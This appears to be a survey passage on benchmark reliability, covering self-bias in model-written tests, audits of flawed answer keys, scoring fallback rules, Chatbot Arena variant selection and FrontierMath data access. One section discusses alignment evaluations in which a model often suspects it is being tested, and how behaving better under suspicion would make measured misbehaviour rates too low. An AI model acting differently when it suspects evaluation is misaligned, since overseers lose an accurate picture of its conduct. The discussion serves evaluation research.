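relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

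Suppose a model scores 72% on its own mathematics test and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.20. On a human-written test, the model scores 66% and the reference models again average 60%, so its relative score is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Across seven models, Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

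The researchers then looked for the cause by letting each model control only one part of a test. When a model supplied only the answer key for human-written questions, its relative score in mathematics rose by 0.092. When it only reworded the questions, its relative score rose by 0.021. Wrong answer keys accounted for about 67% of the separate effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

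Errors in an answer key help the model that wrote it because the model tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose the key is wrong for 12 of 100 questions, and the model repeats 8 of those wrong answers. It gets 8 points for them, while a better model that answers all 12 correctly gets none for those 12. This problem is easy to miss in tests with clear right answers, where people tend to worry less about bias.

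Yuan and colleagues found that contamination had probably raised some models' scores on the public tests that serve as the human-written standard. Subtracting an inflated score makes a model's self-bias look smaller than it is.

Their remedy has several models share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and check their answer keys against one another's answers. It then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged results. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

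Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging. In mathematics, with one of the two generation methods tested, sharing and checking reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple merging then reduced it to 0.022, and weighting to 0.014. If five models each write a fifth of a test, a model's advantage on its own questions affects only a fifth of its score. Merging therefore dilutes the advantage but doesn't remove it. If each model gains 10 points on its own fifth, all five still score 2 points higher than an equally good model that wrote none of the questions.

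### Tests that run the answer

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, looked for self-bias in computer security tests and found none that was systematic. GPT-5 invented 40 web applications for models to program. It also wrote tests of whether each program works, and attacks that reveal whether it is secure. Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder joined it in writing sample programs, on which the system tried out the tests. Gemini 3 Pro then led the construction of another 40 applications, with sample programs from Llama 3.3, Codestral and Grok 4 as well as its own.

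If models did better on their own tests, GPT-5 and its helpers should have done unusually well on the first set, and Gemini 3 Pro and its helpers on the second. The two sets differed slightly in difficulty, so the researchers fitted a line to the scores of six models that had built neither set. Neither group of builders deviated systematically from that line. The two sets also ranked models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.93 for programs that worked and 0.91 for programs that were also secure.

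The main difference from the earlier experiments is probably the scoring. A computer runs each program to test whether an attack succeeds, so the result does not depend on a model's judgment of the program or on an answer key that the model wrote from memory. The system accepts an attack only if it works against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. The researchers checked 71 of the generated attacks by hand and found one unsound. The task also differs from translation out of Bemba because all the leading models write English specifications and common programming languages well.

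The evidence against self-bias is limited. A line fitted to six models is not precise enough to rule out a small advantage. Some of the six, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are also related to the builders. If related models share a builder's advantage, comparing builders with them could hide part of it.

As with ImageNet-v2, models ranked similarly on the old and new tests, but their scores differed. The best model wrote working and secure programs for 60% of the tasks in BaxBench, a benchmark written by human experts, but for 36% of the 40 tasks whose creation GPT-5 led. The new tasks were larger, and the generated attacks tend to find more weaknesses.

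A reply about medical ethics can't be checked by running it, as code can, so makers of such tests have to separate the models' roles in other ways. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical ethics, used five models to write harmful requests and five others to filter them. Two models graded the replies, and the researchers left both out of the main comparison. Three people also scored 327 of the replies, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the models' grades.

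Some overlap remained between the models used to build the test and the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the requests and was also one of the 22 models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested too, and both had been on the five-model filter panel, which kept a request only if at least two members refused it. This rule reverses the own-vote effect. If exactly one of the other four members refuses a request, the request is kept if the fifth member refuses it and removed if that member complies. A member's own vote can therefore only raise its refusal rate, when that rate is measured on the same answers that were used as votes.

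Liu and colleagues may have removed much of this advantage by turning each request into a conversation of several turns, which meant the final benchmark scored different answers. Claude Opus 4.1, which was not on the panel, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, with both averaging above 9 out of 10 for safety in every turn. The advantage therefore probably explains little of Sonnet's good result, although having a related model on the panel could also have helped Opus slightly.

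### Scenarios that a model recognises as tests

A test item with a correct label and a fair grader can still give a misleading result if the tested model can tell that someone invented the item. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it has an opportunity to deceive them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran such evaluations on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

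A model can consider that it may be in a test without being sure of it or behaving differently because of it. But if suspicion does change its behaviour, the test result can be badly wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, the rate there is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%.

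The size of the error depends on how often the model is suspicious in real use, which evaluators can't infer from the 96% figure alone. If the same model were suspicious in 90% of real conversations, it would misbehave in 1.9% of them, and the test result would be nearly right. Evaluators therefore need to measure suspicion in the same way on invented prompts and on prompts from real use.

Looking only at the cases without suspicion provides limited evidence. In 500 test runs, a suspicion rate of 96% leaves 20 such cases. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour in similar cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Those 20 scenarios may also be unusual, perhaps because they gave the model less opportunity to do harm.

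Prompts from real use don't contain the invented details that reveal a test, and a random sample of them represents what users ask. However, ordinary conversations rarely give a model the opportunity to do something dangerous. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the opportunity being studied, evaluators need about ten million conversations to find 100 examples. They also have to work out afterwards what the right response was. Users may not have agreed to let anyone read their messages.

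Replaying a real conversation is also a problem because the user's second message responds to what an older model said, so it may make no sense after a new model's first reply. Evaluators can keep the older model's replies and test only the last reply, but the new model then has to continue a conversation it would have handled differently. Inventing the user's later messages solves this, but brings back details that the model may recognise as artificial.

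## Item-by-item audits of published benchmarks

Researchers can also check a finished benchmark one item at a time. An auditor works out the answer to each question, compares it with the reference label and checks whether the scoring rule accepts correct answers. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong sorts the flaws into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that expects "4" and rejects "4.00". Auditors then correct or remove the flawed items and score the systems again.

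Auditing a benchmark item by item takes a lot of work. MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Auditors therefore usually check only some of the items, and what they can conclude about the benchmark depends on which ones they choose.

### What a sample of items can show

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presents MMLU-Redux, an expert check of 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. More than 9% of the questions checked had errors, but the estimated rate for all of MMLU is 6.49%. The two figures differ because equal samples give small subjects too much weight. For example, if 50% of the questions are flawed in a subject with 100 questions and 2% are flawed in a subject with 1,500, the two rates average 26%, but only 5% of all the questions (80 of 1,600) are flawed. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors, and about a third had a wrong answer key.

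More often, auditors start with the items that systems get wrong, because flaws are more common there. *From Small to Large*, the study that hid medical benchmark questions from models, also measured the size of this difference. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys for three groups of questions. The table counts only the objections that a second review upheld.

| Group of questions | Questions checked | Answer keys flagged | Share flagged |
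|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed them | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models solved them | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor flagged 65 of the 107 answer keys in the top row, but those 107 questions came from a total of 3,076, so the flags amount to about 2% of all the questions. The bottom row serves as a control. The auditor found no flaws in its 60 questions, which shows that the auditor did not object to everything, although a true rate of up to 5% would be compatible with that result. Of the 65 flagged keys, the auditor judged only 18 wrong and one outdated. The rest belonged to questions that were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. No doctors reviewed these judgments.

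An audit that starts from failed items also misses some flaws. If a scoring rule accepts bad answers, the item looks solved and nobody checks it. And if auditors examine only one system's failures, they may correct the scoring in that system's favour. *The Shared Word* (2026) describes this second problem in its own set of Dutch puzzles, each of which asks for a word that fits three clues. Some rejected answers fitted all three, but the puzzle makers had at first reviewed wrong answers from only a few models, which was unfair to the others. They then reviewed every remaining rejected answer that had occurred at least six times and rescored all the models with the longer answer key.

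### Software tasks taken from old code changes

When someone reports a problem in open-source software, a programmer may submit a code change that fixes it, together with tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from such reports and changes in 12 Python projects. A model receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. It solves the task if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

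The programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change, not every reasonable solution. Some tests therefore require details missing from the report. OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then commonly reported scores on this set when they released new models.

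In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a specific implementation, and in 26 they checked for functions that the description left out. The other seven had various problems.

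One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram tool show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. A model that fixes the problem without creating a function of that name fails because the tests cannot start. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three problems. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

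The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the 138 audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the other 362 tasks had no such flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. This assumption is reasonable for overly strict tests, because o3 consistently passed the tests for those 362 tasks, but the audit could not show how many of them had tests that were too weak. Even at 16.4%, about one task in six was flawed despite the earlier review by three engineers. If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% would leave less than three points for improvement.

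GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. Information about the original change was apparently in its training data, which is a form of contamination.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce anything it had memorized about the task. All three models reproduced the original code change or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and could have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest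 cases for this. The results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each one had seen or how much this raised its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. In July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which also audited SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about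 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

These percentages describe the whole public set, because the filter examined every task. They could be too low if the filter overlooked broken tasks. They could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so it is unknown how often they would have called an unflagged task broken. The medical audit checked for this with a group of 60 easy questions.

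Flaws in SWE-Bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. In some tasks, the tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Such tests only partly explain how a model could score 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks were broken. By the engineers' count, 24.7% of the tasks were broken in other ways, mostly through overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions. If those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, or 76.7% by the agent review's count. So the best model must have passed some tasks that the auditors considered unfair. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution, or the auditors may have been too strict.

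OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and it chose the 138 tasks in the first audit based on its own model's failures. This is a reason for caution about its audits, although some of the findings were unfavourable to OpenAI. It reported contamination in its own model, and five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, it said the recommendation had been a mistake. The tasks are public, so anyone can check the published examples. Independent auditors would still be better placed to decide which benchmarks the industry should stop using.

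### Questions kept because models failed them

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam and wanted questions too hard for existing models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. It went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review. The two organizations offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author of the paper.

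As with other filter panels, this kind of screening increases the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, about 19% (13,000) survived the screening. If nearly all the questions with wrong reference answers survived, their share would have grown by a factor of about 5.4, turning an initial error rate of 3% into 16%. The real factor is uncertain because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

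Human reviewers missed these errors, even though they had graduate degrees in their fields and there were two rounds of review. The instructions did not require them to verify the full explanation of an answer if this would take more than five minutes, which is little time for a question meant to be too hard for the best models.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It searched published research with its own agent, had experts assess a sample, and concluded that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting a fraction of a second, and chemists expect it would be a solid.

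The makers later ran their own check on questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two figures differ partly because the checks covered different subjects and used different methods. FutureHouse looked for published evidence against each answer, while the makers relied on expert judgment. An expert may accept an answer that a thorough search would cast doubt on, and a search may turn up a paper that contradicts a correct answer. Neither figure applies to the mathematics questions, which the exam emphasises and whose answers people can often prove.

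The errors mattered less when models scored very low. In the original paper, OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, so it rarely lost a point because a reference answer was wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If 18% of the reference answers were wrong, and the model never matched a wrong one, it would have answered about 90% of the remaining questions correctly. Wrong reference answers could then account for most of its apparent failures.

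The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). The 74.2% score on the original came from a different model, so the two scores do not show how much the refinement changed the results.

### When every model disagrees with the answer key

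Strong models can help auditors find wrong answer keys in easier tests. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) summarises their preprint of December 1. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other.

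One question was about how buying an entertainment system made in China would affect American net exports and GDP. The answer key listed both as falling, but all twelve models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would not change. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to American spending as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of these errors, so 29 were new. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 answer keys among the 5,406 questions, but all twelve models' answers differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the method found 40% of the known errors. If it found the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found would imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is rough, because the errors nobody has noticed may be harder to find than the known ones. The 2.9% is lower than MMLU-Redux's 6.49% partly because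 the latter also includes unclear questions.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a wrong answer key on harder tests, because models also share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares three models' answers on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the usable answers matched each other but not the key. When two models both got a question wrong according to the key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. The paper therefore treats the 134 questions as candidates for human review. Wrong keys could have caused some of the matching "errors", since two models that both answer correctly will choose the same option.

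*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when all eight model answers to a medical test question agreed, they were wrong in 13.4% of cases on MedQA, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of these cases may be errors in the answer keys. On MedXpertQA, though, shared mistakes by the models are probably the main cause. The models agreed on 29% of its questions, so wrong keys could explain every case only if about 23% of the test's keys were wrong.

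Auditors can narrow down the cases by showing the models evidence against their shared answer. On three of the medical tests, this changed the majority answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where that answer was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Most of the wrong answers did not change, so experts would still have to read the questions.

Known errors in an answer key can also help detect memorisation. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that models which match wrong keys may have memorised them, because a model that knows the right answer should not give the wrong one. A model could also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, so a few matches are only weak evidence.

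### What changes when auditors remove flawed items

The 63 wrong MMLU answer keys cannot change the ranking of the twelve models tested, because all twelve lost a point on each of them. The 51 known errors that the method missed are more likely to affect a comparison. On some of them, one model may have gained a point by matching a wrong key while another lost one by answering correctly.

In the medical audit, researchers removed all 125 flagged questions and found that the twelve models stayed in the same order, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. The scores changed more than the order. Flash rose from 86.8% to 89.9%, and Pro rose from 86.8% to 89.6%. A hospital that requires at least 88% accuracy would therefore reject both models before the audit and accept both afterwards.

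The stable order is not very surprising. All twelve models had missed 65 of the 125 removed questions, so removing those could not affect the ranking. The other 60 made up 2% of the test, so removing them could change the gap between two models by at most about two points, and only if one model had answered them all correctly and the other none. The result is still informative for the top two models, which were only about half a point apart. It is less informative for the weaker models, because the auditor did not check most of the questions on which the leading models agreed and weaker models failed.

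Label errors sometimes affect model rankings. *From Small to Large* cites a 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, who estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten common test sets were wrong. They found that two models could swap places in the ranking if the share of wrong labels were a few percentage points higher.

For software tasks, Li compared how systems ranked on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with how they ranked on the 1,699 tasks from which the engineers had chosen those 500. Two of the 276 pairs of systems changed order between the two sets. Random selections of 500 tasks usually produce between zero and six such changes, and Li did not establish that any pair had truly reversed. The 2024 review therefore had no detectable effect on the order of these systems, although it did change their scores and the gaps between them. The comparison does not test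 the effect of also removing the flawed tasks that remained in the 500.

Small leads on SWE-bench Verified may not mean much. Li cites a study of its top thirty submissions that found no statistically significant difference between any system and the one ranked next to it. Removing flawed tasks could easily change the order of systems with such close scores, but so could a different random selection of sound tasks.

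### Scoring rules as instruments

A score can also be wrong when every question and answer key is right, because the scoring program can misidentify the model's answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the scoring programs of eight benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. These programs usually look for an option's letter, such as "A". If they find none, they use a fallback rule that leaderboard readers seldom hear about.

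MMAD, one of the eight, has questions about whether industrial parts are defective. A model asked to choose between "Yes" and "No" replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's scoring program chose the option whose spelling was closest to the reply, however poor the match. That option was "Yes", so the program marked the reply correct. When a reply matches no option, MMMU's program picks one at random, and MathVision's marks the reply wrong.

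Hasan and Lwowski saved the replies of five open models to 1,670 MMAD questions and scored them under different fallback rules. Two of the models often failed to give an answer letter.

| Model | Replies without a usable letter | Accuracy, closest option | Accuracy, marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The choice of rule changed these models' accuracy by 21 and 22 percentage points. The scores of the other three models did not change at all, because they answered with clear letters. If u is the share of replies without a usable letter, and h is the share of those replies that the fallback marks correct, the fallback adds

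u × h

to the score, compared with marking them all wrong. For Pixtral-12B, this is 0.29 × 0.72, or about 21 points. Choosing at random among four options would add 0.29 × 0.25, or about 7 points. The largest distortions therefore occur on simple yes-or-no questions, especially if the fallback tends to choose the more common answer.

The rule for scoring unclear replies can also change a ranking. Suppose a third model always answers with a letter and scores 60%. It ranks above both models in the table if the program marks unclear replies wrong, but below both if the program chooses the closest option.

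Neither rule accurately scores replies that have no usable letter. Human annotators read 110 such replies from the two models. Only 23% chose an option, but the closest-option rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the right answer in words. If that share held for all of Pixtral-12B's unclear replies, its accuracy would be about 49%, much closer to the strict score than to the closest-option score.

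Differences of 22 points are unusual. The fallback changed scores by up to about 9 points on MMMU and about 1 on POPE, an easier test. The five models were also small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and leading models usually follow the required format. But good formatting does not entirely remove the problem. One reasoning model always gave a usable letter, yet its accuracy varied by 9.5 points depending on which of several letters in its reply the program counted. Of the thirteen scoring scripts released with MMAD, eleven use the last letter and two use the first. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmark makers report how often models fail to give a usable answer, and give scores under at least two scoring rules.

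## Observed effects of who controls the data

Hasan and Lwowski could compare scoring rules because they had saved the models' replies. In many evaluations, only one organisation holds such data, and it decides who sees them first and which scores to publish. Outsiders can rarely run experiments on these decisions, so researchers study existing evaluations using published records, the organisations' statements and whatever data they can collect from outside.

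### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so developers cannot simply memorise a fixed set of items.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sports statisticians also use. Each model i has a strength π_i, and the chance that it beats model j is

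P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The method can compare two models that have never been paired in a battle by using their results against shared opponents. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of battles, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models. They also collected 5,800 battles from Arena's website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Some companies were testing several unreleased variants of a model at once and were free to publish only one variant's score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

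These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its developer. They also cover only the three months before the launch of Llama 4, so they do not show that Meta usually tests more variants than its competitors.

### Why the best of several equal variants scores too high

Suppose a company tests several variants that all have a true score of 1,200. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The company publishes only the highest score.

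| Variants tested | Average published score | Chance that it is at least 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 16% |
| 2 | 1,206 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,215 | 82% |
| 27 | 1,220 | 99% |

One variant has a 16% chance of scoring 1,210 or more by luck. With ten variants, the chance that at least one does is about 82% (1 − 0.84^10). A rival that submits one equally good model will score 1,200 on average, so it will usually rank below the best of the ten.

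Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena under two names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

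The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary, but about 50 points from twenty in its main text. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That fits the calculation above if the standard error is about 5 points instead of 10, since the highest score among 50 equal variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high.

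The operators add that the excess shrinks as new votes arrive. If a variant's score was 15 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 5 points. The excess is therefore largest when the score first appears, which is probably when most people read about the model.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing, but not of hiding the other variants' scores. LMArena's first public reply said that it publishes only the score of the released model. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the reply did not address the problem of selection.

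Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard from the one it released to the public. Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

### Who receives the prompts

A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, so it collects more data about what voters ask when its model appears in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from its share of battles.

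| Recipient | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private. LMArena complained that the researchers had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The last two rows add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mainly about which models to call open. The data behind the shares also overlaps, because each battle sends the same prompt to two models.

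The differences have several causes. Developers that test more variants receive more prompts. Arena also showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired.

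Retiring models can also distort scores. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but retired early keeps a score based mostly on English battles. In a simulation with four models, the researchers showed that retiring one while the mix of tasks changed could reorder all four. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

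Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena's data helps a developer by training three versions of a small model with the same budget but different amounts of Arena data. They evaluated the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
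| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain. LMArena points out that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it has fixed prompts and no human voters. Models' results on the two are closely correlated, but training for one may not raise the score on the other by as much. The researchers treat the flat MMLU results as a sign that the model had adapted narrowly to Arena. That is possible, but the model may also have become better at open-ended conversation in general, which MMLU's multiple-choice questions might not show.

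Part of the gain could come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of those the researchers received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts can therefore prepare for some of the next month's.

Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use the data in this way, but they have no direct evidence of it. Their records show that some companies had more opportunity to influence their scores, and the experiment suggests how much a company might gain, but neither shows what the companies intended. Meta may have tested 27 variants simply to find the one people liked best, which is ordinary product development. Picking the highest score would still have biased that score upwards.

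The researchers also had an interest in the matter, since eight of the thirteen worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this. LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also says any developer could test variants and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

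### What Arena has changed

In May 2025 LMArena began to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025. Any model that a developer tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes.

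The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It keeps a public list of retired models and reweights battles so that showing some models more often should not bias the scores.

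Arena still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, so it has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. It also still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. In its 2025 policy, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. In its current policy, it says that it releases "a fraction" of its data, which could include all the votes, but it no longer promises to publish them all.

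Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include model developers, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), so Arena now earns money from companies that it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that payments affect scores. Outsiders could check whether they do if Arena published the votes and the private results.

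### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

The main concern with a fixed benchmark is who can see the answers. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

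Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owned the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not at first explain who owned the problems or could see them.

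Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so more systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch also said the organisation should have pushed harder for openness from the start (quoted in The Decoder's *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

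OpenAI says it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Outsiders cannot verify this, and OpenAI's access to the data does not alone disprove it. When Epoch tested o3 itself in April 2025, the model scored lower than OpenAI had reported. The two tests may have differed in computing power, software and choice of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI misused the solutions.

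Better evidence comes from comparing results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* report this comparison for two later models. Tiers 1–3 are FrontierMath's main set, and Tier 4 is a harder extension.

| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solution | Solved, solution withheld |
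|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

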